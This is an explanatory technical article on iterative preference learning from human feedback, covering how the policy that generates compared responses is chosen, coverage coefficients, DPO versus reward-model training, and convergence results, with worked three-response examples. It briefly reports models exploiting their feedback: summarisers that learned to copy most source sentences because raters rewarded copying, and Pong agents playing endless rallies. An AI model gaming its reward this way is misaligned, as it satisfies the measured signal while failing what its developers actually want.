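# Choosing the policy that generates new comparisons in iterative preference learning from human feedback

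## How comparisons are collected in rounds, and why the source of the responses matters

Iterative preference learning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as helpfulness or a good summary. It works because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The training alternates between gathering judgements and updating the model. Before each new batch of judgements, developers have to choose which model writes the responses that the raters will see. The current version of the model is the obvious choice, but they could also use the starting model, a checkpoint (a copy saved earlier in training) or an entirely different model.

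Researchers call a language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about learning from rewards. A policy π assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and sampling from it means drawing a response according to those probabilities. The sampling policy is the policy, or pair of policies, that generates the responses to be compared.

### One round

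A round starts with a set of prompts. For each prompt, the sampling policy writes two responses and a rater marks the better one. The prompt, responses and label make up one comparison. The developers retrain the model on the comparisons, and the retrained model usually becomes the sampling policy for the next round. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe this process as T rounds of m comparisons each. Before each round, the developer uses all the data so far to choose a pair of policies, one for each response. They consider choosing this pair the main technical difficulty.

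Versions of the loop differ in which comparisons they keep. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the current policy writes both responses and each update uses only the newest batch. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare summaries and retrained on all the comparisons collected up to that point, a natural choice when labels are expensive. Many teams and most experiments use a reward model or another language model as the rater instead of a person.

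Researchers used this loop before applying it to language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and kept collecting choices as the agents improved. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, in a test with synthetic labels computed from the true score, the agents did poorly. In the game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the loop to language models, with human raters supplying new labels continuously. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021)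 repeated the cycle many times, with people comparing outputs of the best policy so far.

### From comparisons to a new policy

To learn from a label, one needs an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response a to a prompt has a true reward r(a), and that a rater prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

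If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of the rewards.

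Real raters fit the model only roughly. The formula implies that the error rate falls to zero as the gap grows, but people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one choice in ten was random. People also often disagree about ordinary material. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of summary comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

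The aim of training is a policy that earns high reward without straying too far from the reference policy π0, the fine-tuned model that training starts from. Formally, one maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E[r] is the average reward of the responses that π writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π0) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π comes to favour text that π0 would rarely write. The KL weight β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward estimates rest.

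This problem has an exact solution, the target policy:

π*(a) = π0(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. This target is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β, so a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger.

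There are two common routes from comparisons to an approximation of π*. The older one first trains a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. It fits the scores by minimising −log σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)) summed over the comparisons, where a⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and a⁻ the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn high scores, less the KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the formula for π* gives r(a) = β·log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β·log Z, so a policy already implies a set of rewards. Put these into the Bradley-Terry formula and Z cancels, because it is the same for both responses. This is fortunate, since computing it would mean summing over every possible text. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly over π:

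−log σ( β·log[π(a⁺)/π0(a⁺)] − β·log[π(a⁻)/π0(a⁻)] ).

The sampling policy appears in neither loss and matters only through the pairs that end up in the data. A response that is never compared can influence the result only by resembling others that were. Ziegler and colleagues explain that when all the pairs come from the starting model, the reward model learns on one kind of text and then has to score the rather different text that the trained policy writes.

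They also measured the effect by asking human raters to compare policies trained on 60,000 labels each, with and without fresh comparisons of the policy's own outputs. Raters preferred the summaries from the policy trained with fresh comparisons on 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% of news articles. Fresh comparisons made no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. The summarisation gap is probably real, but its size is unreliable. In the same Reddit evaluations, a model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 on 60% of posts, which suggests a lot of noise between training runs.

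### Offline, online and on-policy

Offline learning uses a fixed set of comparisons. Online learning gathers new ones during training, using responses from intermediate versions of the model. Hybrid learning starts with an existing dataset and adds new comparisons to it. Meta did this for Llama 2, adding about 1.4 million new comparisons to 1.5 million open-source ones, by Xiong and colleagues' count. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that offline methods are much simpler and cheaper to run.

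Comparison data are on-policy if the responses come from the policy now in training, and off-policy otherwise. *BPO* (2024) warns against treating "online" and "on-policy" as synonyms. For example, a developer might collect new labels every week on responses from the latest version of the model but keep training on comparisons from earlier weeks. The learning is then online, but the data are partly off-policy because older versions of the model generated some of the responses.

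"Online" and "on-policy" have no settled meaning in practice. Strictly, a batch of responses stops being on-policy at the first update, because the model then differs from the version that generated it. Kim and colleagues therefore call batched methods only partly online. Lambert reports that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely, for preference data whose responses come from the current family of models.

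The bigger disagreement is over whether reinforcement learning against a reward model counts as online. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies it as online, since each new response is scored immediately. Xiong and colleagues classify it as offline if the reward model stays fixed, since nobody consults the raters again. Their usage is more helpful for questions about labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' offline runs on the style tasks, the policy wrote two million continuations during training, but the smallest successful runs used only 5,000 human comparisons, all of text from the starting model, so the new continuations added no information about what people prefer.

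### Why the labels come in large batches

In principle, one could update the sampling policy after every label. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this, retraining their reward model 19 times while the policy was still learning, and afterwards advised against it. Data collection, reward modelling and policy training all had to run at once, so a bug in one stopped all three, and it was hard to debug one without switching the others off. Quality control suffered most. By the time they identified a careless rater, that person's labels might already have shaped the reward model. They also failed to notice that raters were rewarding summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Their models trained on 60,000 labels copied 71% of their sentences when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% when summarizing news articles. They recommended instead collecting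 a batch of labels, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then collecting the next batch.

Commercial labelling also favours longer rounds. According to Lambert, human comparisons typically arrive weekly under a contract of about six weeks, buyers must book raters for fields such as mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and a contract of around $500,000 counts as small. An automatic judge removes most of these delays, so experiments that use one can run short rounds that would be awkward with people. Human raters label thousands of comparisons from a poorly chosen sampling policy before anyone can correct it.

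### Sampling for information

The policy that generates responses for comparison can differ from the one that is released. A comparison is useful for what its label reveals, and a label on two excellent, nearly identical responses reveals very little. Xiong and colleagues therefore use two policies in their algorithm. The first is the best current guess at π*, and the policy eventually released comes from its successive versions. The second is used only to make the comparisons more informative, so its shortfall in quality does not count against the result. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier taken a similar approach, showing raters summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and various baselines, along with those written by the original Reddit posters.

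Developers have the most freedom to choose the sampling policy when they use paid raters, who don't need the answers for themselves. Some companies also collect preferences from customers during ordinary use, by showing two responses and asking which is better. In that case, a weak sampling policy gives worse answers to people who wanted help.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, and that β is 0.5.

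| Response | True reward r | Reference policy π0 | exp(r/β) | Target policy π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 403 | 0.72 |

The starting model, π0, nearly always writes A, the worst of the three responses. The target policy writes C most of the time, 72 times as often as π0 does.

Suppose we draw 1,000 pairs from π0 and send them to a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model. In about 818 pairs the two responses are identical, so the label is useless. (Real responses seldom match word for word, but a model that strongly favors a few responses will produce many near-duplicates.) About 162 pairs compare A with B, 18 compare A with C, and 2 compare B with C, so about 20 of the 1,000 labels involve C, the response that matters most.

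Twenty labels are enough to suggest that C is good but not to estimate how good. C loses one of these comparisons on average, but there is about a one in three chance that it loses none. In that case the best-fitting reward for C is infinite, and DPO run to convergence would put all the probability on C instead of 72%. With a batch of 100 pairs, there is roughly a one in seven chance that C is never compared with another response.

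These numbers are mild by the standards of the field. Kim and colleagues describe worst-case proofs that rest on a starting policy so lopsided that it would probably never produce the best response. Large models can also move far from their starting point in training, and Xiong and colleagues cite a KL divergence above 25 between a tuned model and the model it started from. If that figure is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the tuned model's typical responses are tens of billions of times less likely under the starting model than under the tuned one.

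If π* wrote both responses instead, about 403 of the 1,000 pairs would compare C with A or B, but the developer does not yet have π*. Picking A, B and C with equal chances would give slightly more, 444 pairs, but this is not an option with real text, because almost every possible string of words is gibberish. The responses have to come from a policy that already writes sensible text, and the developer must choose that policy before knowing which responses are good.

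## Coverage: which responses the data must contain

In the example with three responses, the target policy π* generates C 72% of the time, but only about 20 of 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy π0 include it. Researchers call this kind of mismatch poor coverage, and they state most results about sampling policies in terms of coverage. Almost all of those results are theorems that assume raters either follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly or give numerical scores that are right on average.

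### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define the coverage coefficient of π* by a sampling policy π as

Cov(π*|π) = E_π*[π*(a)/π(a)] = Σ π*(a)²/π(a),

averaged over prompts. For each response that π* writes, one asks how many times likelier it is under π* than under π, and takes the average. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical and larger otherwise. It is infinite if π never writes something that π* does.

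For π0 in the example, with β = 0.5, responses A, B and C contribute 0.03, 0.16 and 51.9 to the coefficient, so it is about 52 and nearly all of it comes from C. With β = 1, the target policy produces C only 15% of the time, and the coefficient falls to about 3. A sampling policy that chose A, B and C with equal probability would have a coefficient of 1.7 at β = 0.5.

The ratio matters because a reward estimate learned from one policy's responses has to work on another's. Let e(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

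E_π*|e| = E_π[(π*/π)·|e|] ≤ √E_π[(π*/π)²] · √E_π[e²] = √Cov · √E_π[e²].

So the average error on the target's responses is at most √Cov times the root-mean-square error on the sampling policy's responses. For a coefficient of 52, that factor is 7.2. An estimate that is right about A and B but wrong by one unit about C comes very close to this limit. C makes up 1% of π0's responses and 72% of the target's, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on π0's responses, while the average error on the target's is 0.72. Squared error usually falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy on the target's responses grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient.

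Many papers use the largest ratio instead of the average. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) takes the maximum of π*(a)/π0(a) over all prompts and responses, which is 72 in the example. The maximum is never below the average, and it is much more sensitive to rare prompts because a single prompt on which π0 does badly sets the value for the whole problem.

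### How bad coverage can get

Dividing the formula for π* by π0 gives π*(a)/π0(a) = exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that π0 generates. Z is therefore at least as large as exp(r/β) for the response with the lowest reward, so the ratio cannot exceed exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Huang and colleagues use this limit to discard, before learning starts, every candidate policy whose ratio to π0 exceeds it.

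| β | Target's probability of C | Coverage coefficient | Largest ratio | exp(R/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 3.1 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 52 | 72 | 403 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 99 | 99.6 | 163,000 |

In the example, the exponential limit soon stops mattering because π0 produces C once in 100 responses, so even a target that always produced C would be only 100 times as likely to produce it. Coverage is much worse when π0 almost never produces the good responses. In the worst case, π0 gives the best response a probability of about exp(−R/β) and the worst response the rest, which makes the coefficient about a quarter of exp(R/β). With a reward range of 3 and β = 0.1, the coefficient is about 2.7 trillion.

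Such small probabilities are ordinary for text, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). If the target gives each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times the probability that π0 does, it gives the whole response about 14,000 times the probability. By Jensen's inequality, the coefficient is at least exp(KL(π*‖π0)), and the same holds with any other policy in place of π*. The tuned model mentioned earlier has a KL divergence above 25 from its starting point, so its coefficient is above 70 billion.

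If these numbers told the whole story, preference learning on long responses would be hopeless.

### Coverage of features

The calculation so far treats responses as unrelated, so a label comparing A with B reveals nothing about C. Real reward models generalise across responses. Theorists usually represent this by describing each response a with a list of d numbers, its features φ(a), and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them.

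*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data contain only the first two. The step from the first response to the second is exactly half the step from the first to the third. If reward is linear in the features and raters prefer the second to the first by some margin, the third must be better than the first by twice that margin, even though no rater has seen it. This also helps explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. When the data contain only mediocre responses, the probability may be moving to better ones outside the data. It can also move to worse ones if the features don't support the extrapolation.

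Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a coefficient. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of the responses that π writes. The coverage of π* by π is the smallest number C for which

V(π*) ⪯ C·V(π).

The symbol ⪯ means that for every weighted sum of the features, the variance under π* is at most C times the variance under π. This constant C never exceeds the largest ratio of probabilities and can be far smaller. Suppose a single feature, equal to the true reward, describes the responses A, B and C. Its variance is 0.166 under π0 and 1.40 under π* at β = 0.5, so the constant is 8.5. If each response has its own feature, so that nothing learned about one response applies to the others, the constant rises to 21.

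Variance works poorly as a measure of coverage when the target nearly always produces the same response. At β = 0.25, the target produces response C 99.6% of the time, so its variance is close to zero and the single-feature coefficient drops to 0.1, even though the ratio-based coefficient has risen to 99. Kim and colleagues handle this by separately assuming that the target's variance is at least some amount λ in every direction.

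### Coverage of differences

Unlike ordinary reward data, comparison labels depend only on reward differences, so they can measure only how much better the target policy's responses are than some baseline. In the theory, this baseline is a reference policy, often π0, and the data must cover the difference between the target and reference policies.

Xiong and colleagues measure this with the matrix

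Σ = λI + Σ_pairs (φ(a¹) − φ(a²))(φ(a¹) − φ(a²))ᵀ,

where λ is a small constant (unrelated to Kim and colleagues' λ) and I is the identity matrix. Each pair contributes through the difference between its two responses, so near-duplicates add almost nothing. If π writes both responses independently, the average contribution for a given prompt is twice the feature covariance, which is why Kim and colleagues' definition suits comparisons too.

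Their offline guarantee bounds how far the learned policy falls short of any chosen policy π:

shortfall ≤ 2b · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), with v = E_π[φ] − E_ref[φ].

The vector v is the average features of π minus those of the reference policy, and b depends on the number of features and the size of the rewards. The square root is small if many pairs in the data differ along v. Suppose the target policy is more accurate than the reference policy but has the same tone. The data must then include pairs that differ in accuracy. Pairs that differ only in tone don't improve the bound, so the data doesn't need them.

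Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this beyond weighted sums of features. Take any candidate reward function r̃, and let

Δ(a, b) = [r(a) − r(b)] − [r̃(a) − r̃(b)]

be its error about the gap between responses a and b. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates, of

E[Δ(a, b)], with a from the target and b from the reference, divided by √E[Δ(a, b)²] over the pairs in the data,

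or zero if this is negative. It is large if some candidate looks right on the pairs that raters saw and yet badly underrates the target against the reference. If the target and the reference are the same policy, it is zero, because there is no difference left to learn. When π0 writes both responses and also serves as the reference, and the candidates include every possible reward function, the coefficient works out as √((Cov − 1)/2), or about 5 in the example.

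The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows with the square of this coefficient, divided by ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall in plain reward, with no KL penalty. It also contains a factor κ², which doesn't depend on coverage. κ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the possible range of reward gaps, so it is about 5 if rewards span 1 unit and 22 if they span 3. When one response is far better than the other, nearly every label favors it, so it takes many labels to learn how large the gap is.

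Zhan and colleagues also show that the data must cover whole responses. Covering each situation and action separately is often enough in multi-step tasks where the learner observes a reward at every step, but not when it learns from comparisons of whole sequences. They construct problems in which the data cover every step well and the reward is a simple sum over steps, yet the error stays above a fixed level however many comparisons one collects. Coverage of whole sequences can be exponentially worse than coverage of steps, as with the 100-token response above.

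### Which policies the data must cover

The learning method determines how much of the response space the data must cover. Zhan and colleagues' method needs the least coverage. It keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. For each policy, it finds the smallest advantage over a reference policy under any of these functions, then chooses the policy whose smallest advantage is largest. A policy that relies on responses missing from the data does poorly by this measure, because those responses get a low reward under at least one of the functions kept. With this approach, called pessimism, the data need to cover only the one policy that the learner is meant to match. If the reference is the policy that generated the data, the chosen policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as that policy.

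But searching over all policies and all plausible reward functions is computationally hard. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces the search with a game between a policy and a model. This method is practical to run and keeps a guarantee under whole-sequence coverage. Kang and Oh tested it on continuous control tasks, not on text.

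Standard DPO has no such safeguard, and Song and colleagues prove that it needs π0 to cover every policy, meaning that some constant C satisfies π(a)/π0(a) ≤ C for all responses a and all policies π. Their counterexample has three responses, of which π0 generates only two. A DPO policy can give both of these slightly less probability than π* does and give the rest to the third. If its implied rewards for the first two are 0.05 too low and β is 0.5, the third response gets about 10% of the probability. The KL divergence from π0 is then infinite, and the value of the policy is minus infinity. More labels on the first two responses would not help, because the DPO loss on those pairs depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which stays the same when both shrink by the same factor.

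A real language model gives every string some probability, so the infinity never occurs in practice. The condition is still impractical for text, because C must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 53 tokens, as in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, there are about 10^249 possible responses. The guarantee for DPO becomes meaningful only if the model's structure rules out most conceivable policies.

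Song and colleagues prove that a condition between these two is enough for online RLHF, by which they mean reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, with no new labels. If the reward model's scores never exceed R′ in absolute value, the resulting policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from π0, so the data need to cover only the policies inside that "KL ball".

Online RLHF can have a weaker coverage condition than DPO, but the difference can be small. With scores of up to 3 and β = 0.5, the ball has a radius of 12. In the three-response example, the most extreme policy, which always writes C, has a divergence of only 4.6. The ball therefore contains every policy, and the condition is no weaker than DPO's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios. They conjecture that coverage of π* alone would not be enough for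 online RLHF, because the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism.

They also tested the mechanism by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. They trained on the human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, and GPT-4 judged the results. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from π0 fell from 69 to 49. For a model half that size, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, and the divergence fell from 45 to 27. With three runs per method, the drops in divergence and the larger model's gain in win rate are well outside the noise, but the smaller model's gain is less certain. So DPO struggles with poor coverage partly because the policy drifts towards responses that the data don't cover. Fresh samples can limit this drift without new labels, but they don't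 show which of the unfamiliar responses are good.

### Coverability

All the definitions so far take the sampling policy as given. A developer who can choose it would like to know how good the best choice could be. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this coverability. For a class Π of policies, it is the smallest worst-case ratio that any single data distribution μ can achieve:

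coverability of Π = min over μ of [ max over π in Π and responses a of π(a)/μ(a) ].

For a single step, coverability provably equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to each. If the class contains only π0 and π* from the example, at β = 0.5, these highest probabilities are 0.90 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.72 for C, so the coverability is 1.74. Some distribution therefore covers both policies to within a factor of 1.74, although π0 covers π* only to within a factor of 72. A class of K policies has a coverability of at most K, because an equal mixture of the policies covers each of them to within a factor of K. The coverability is much lower if the policies mostly write the same responses.

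The paper's main theorem is that low coverability makes online learning efficient even if the learner does not know which distribution μ achieves it. Regret over T rounds grows in proportion to the square root of the product of coverability and T, apart from factors for the length of the task and the complexity of the function class. In each round, the optimistic algorithm follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable estimate that still fits the data. Either that estimate is right, or the learner collects data where it was wrong. Low coverability limits how often new policies can lead the learner into very unfamiliar situations. The theorem concerns ordinary reinforcement learning with observed rewards, but later work on preferences uses the concept of coverability.

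Coverage of a single policy is enough for a pessimistic offline learner, but Xie and colleagues prove that it does not guarantee efficient online exploration. The policy π* always covers itself perfectly, so the existence of a distribution that covers π* does not indicate how hard it is to find one.

### What poor coverage costs

Coverage also appears in lower bounds, which limit what any learner of a given type can achieve. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that any learner that starts from π0 needs about as many samples as the initial coverage coefficient. The theorem comes from Foster and colleagues, who count the responses a learner draws from the model separately from those for which it requests feedback. Their bound for all algorithms applies to the number of responses drawn.

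If π0 writes the one good response once in 10,000 attempts, and its other responses give no clue to what the good one is, a learner has to generate about 10,000 responses to find it. Foster and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems the number of responses sampled must be at least on the order of the largest ratio π*/π0, even if the algorithm can also sample from any other policy in its class. They use numerical rewards as feedback, but note that their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

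The number of labels can be much smaller than the number of draws, but not in online DPO, where raters label every pair that the current policy generates. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that online DPO can need a number of labels as large as the coverage coefficient. It also introduces a version of DPO with an exploration bonus that needs only about d²/ε² labels, however poorly π0 covers the target. Nobody knows whether the optimisation this version requires can run in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues' algorithm runs efficiently when coverage is moderate. The number of draws it needs depends on coverage, but the number of labels does not.

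This trade benefits a developer who pays human raters, up to a point. Generating 10,000 responses costs far less than labelling 10,000 pairs. But generating 70 billion responses to a prompt is infeasible, however well the developer chooses which ones to label.

Kim and colleagues' own lower bound is about labels, and it applies to learners that only ever see pairs from π0. They show that for n such pairs the error, measured as the KL divergence between π* and the learned policy, is in the worst case at least of the order of

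C/n,

once the error is small, where C is the worst feature-based coverage of π* by any policy within a fixed distance of it. The distance is large enough to include π0. With C = 50, and leaving constants aside, an error of 0.01 takes 5,000 labels and an error of 0.001 takes 50,000. The learner pays the factor of 50 on every further improvement, long after it has seen plenty of good responses. If another language model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage takes the place of π0's.

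The proof uses a π0 chosen to be difficult, so an actual project may do better. But it identifies a limit on how fast the error falls once good responses have been found, which Foster and colleagues' bound does not cover because it concerns only finding them. A learner that resamples from its improving policy can avoid facing the full factor repeatedly, because each batch can have better coverage than the last.

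### How the KL penalty changes the rates

In most older analyses, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², so halving the shortfall ε takes four times as many. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty improves this to 1/ε when ε is small.

With the KL penalty, the shortfall depends on the square of the reward error. The derivation of π* showed that the shortfall of a policy π is exactly β·KL(π‖π*). If π is optimal for slightly wrong rewards, with error e(a), this is about Var(e)/(2β), where the variance is over the target's responses. Squared errors fall as 1/n, so the shortfall does too. Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the response with the highest estimated reward, so a small error can make it switch entirely to a worse response, with a shortfall proportional to the error itself.

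Zhao and colleagues combine this with a two-stage sampling scheme that needs about

max(D²/β², 1/(βε))

labels, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the reward class. D² is another coverage coefficient. It compares the largest squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on any single response with their average squared disagreement on π0's responses. In the three-response example, with no restrictions on the reward function, it is 100, because two candidates might differ only on C. At β = 0.5 the first term is then 400, and the second overtakes it once ε is below 0.005. From there on, better accuracy takes more labels but the price no longer depends on coverage.

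This fits with Kim and colleagues' bound, where the error also falls as 1/n. But an offline learner's label count is multiplied by the coverage coefficient at every level of accuracy, whereas in the two-stage scheme coverage sets a minimum number of labels that doesn't grow with the accuracy required. However, D² depends on how well π0 covers every response, not just the target policy's, so it can be very large for text unless the responses share features. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound also implies that the faster rate is available only when ε is below about β. Developers who lower β to let the policy move further from π0 therefore need more labels initially and must reach a higher accuracy before they benefit from the faster rate.

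### Coverage cannot be measured directly

Nobody can compute the coverage of π* in a real project, because π* depends on the true reward, which the comparisons are meant to reveal.

Calculating the coverage coefficient from an estimated reward can be badly misleading, because the estimate is worst for the responses that are missing from the data. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs from π0 in the three-response example. About one time in seven, none of those pairs will compare C with another response. If the developer then assumes that C is about as good as A, and has estimated B's reward correctly, the coverage coefficient at β = 0.5 comes out as 2.3 instead of the true value of 52.

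Coverage is hard to estimate even when the reward is known. In experiments where a gold reward model replaces the raters, researchers can score any response, but they still need Z, the average of exp(r/β) over π0's full response distribution. If they estimate Z from n samples, the variance of the estimate, divided by Z², is exactly (Cov − 1)/n. A rough estimate therefore takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, and a smaller sample will usually miss the rare high-reward responses and make coverage look better than it is.

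Developers can judge coverage by indirect signs, such as how often one policy's responses beat another's. They can also choose pairs whose differences together cover every direction of feature space, rather than targeting π*. Statisticians call this optimal design. It requires good features but no knowledge of which responses are best.

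## Sampling both responses from the current policy

In the simplest version of the loop, the model being trained generates both responses, with no deliberate search for unfamiliar ones. Most earlier proofs that a learner finds good responses relied on some form of deliberate exploration, so they didn't explain why this simpler method works in practice. Kim and colleagues propose that it works because a better policy is also a better source of comparisons, which they call the coverage improvement principle.

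The example with three responses shows that a poor estimate of the target can still be good enough to collect the data that corrects it. Only about 20 of 1,000 pairs drawn from π0 compare C with another response. Suppose the developer estimates the rewards from these labels and gets A and B right, but puts C's reward at 2 instead of 3. With β = 0.5, the best policy for these estimates writes C 26% of the time, far below the target's 72%. But about 383 of the next 1,000 pairs now compare C with A or B, and the coverage coefficient falls from 52 to 2.1.

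This depends on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy random enough to go on comparing several responses, including some that it currently underrates.

### How each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues study policies of the form

π_θ(a) ∝ π0(a)·exp(θ·φ(a)),

where the features φ(a) are scaled to have length at most 1 and θ is a list of d weights. Theorists call this the linear softmax class. Setting θ to zero gives π0. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the target policy also belongs to the class, and its weights θ* are the reward's weights divided by β. Learning the target then means locating θ*, and the distance ρ between θ and θ* measures the error.

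The probabilities that two policies at distance ρ assign to any response differ by at most a factor of exp(2ρ). Changing the weights multiplies the term exp(θ·φ(a)) by at most exp(ρ), and the normalising constant can contribute another factor of exp(ρ). Let C(ρ) be the worst feature-based coverage of π* by any policy within distance ρ of it. C(ρ) is at most exp(2ρ) and falls to 1 as ρ goes to zero. A bound on the distance between the learner's policy and π* is therefore enough to guarantee the coverage of the next batch, even if θ* is unknown, and a smaller bound gives a better guarantee.

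The proof follows the error through one round. After DPO on n labels, the policy's predicted win probabilities are accurate for pairs like those in the batch, with a mean squared error of roughly d/n. Converting errors in probability into errors in reward gaps costs a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, as in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee. For two independent draws from the sampling policy, the mean squared error in the gap is twice the variance of the reward error. Coverage turns this into a statement about the target's responses, at the cost of a factor of C(ρ). The last step uses the assumption that the target's features vary by at least λ in every direction, so an error that hardly varies over the target's responses must come from weights close to θ*. Together these steps give

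(next distance)² ≤ constant × C(ρ)/n.

A toy version shows how this behaves over several rounds. In it, the constant is one, the bound is exact, and C(ρ) = exp(2ρ). The starting distance is 3, and 100 labels are collected per round.

| Labels so far | Distance | C for the next batch | Labels needed if every pair came from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 403 | – |
| 100 | 2.0 | 56 | 100 |
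| 200 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 730 |
| 300 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 9,100 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 26,500 |

The first batch reduces the distance modestly, from 3 to 2.0, but it cuts the coverage factor from 403 to 56, and the next batch cuts it to 4.4. A learner that keeps sampling from the starting policy has a coverage factor of 403 for every label, so it needs about 26,500 labels to get as close as the on-policy learner does with 400. Further batches of 100 help little. The distance settles at about 0.11 because each update uses only the newest batch, so the noise doesn't shrink as more batches arrive. Using the older labels as well would reduce the distance further.

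The process needs a batch of at least about 45 labels to get started. With 40 labels per round, the first update gives a distance of 3.2, which is worse than the starting point, and the loop makes no progress. In the real analysis, the formula is only an upper bound, so a learner with a smaller batch loses the guarantee but might still improve.

### The convergence theorem

Kim and colleagues' main theorem (Theorem 3.2) concerns K rounds of n labels each, when θ* lies within a known radius ρ₀ of zero. Choose a factor η between 0 and 1 by which the distance should shrink each round, and let

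ξ = 52·exp(4βρ₀)·d^(2/p)·log(9βρ₀Kn/δ) / (λη²n),

where p, between 1 and 2, sets how one measures distance. If n is large enough that ξ is at most of the order of 1/C(ρ₀), then with probability at least 1 − δ

KL(π_K‖π*) ≤ max( e²ξ/β², ρ₀²·η^(2K) ).

The η^(2K) term falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The ξ term is the noise in a single batch. It falls as 1/n and no longer includes the coverage factor. Poor coverage therefore raises the minimum batch size but doesn't slow progress once batches are that large.

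The theorem assumes that the target belongs to the linear softmax class and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If a biased judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to that judge's preferences. The theorem also requires the λ condition on the target's features and some regularity in how C(ρ) grows with distance, which the general limit exp(2ρ) always satisfies. Each update must find the true minimum of the DPO loss, which is realistic for this class, where the loss is convex, but not for a neural network. In every round, the loss compares the policy with the original π0.

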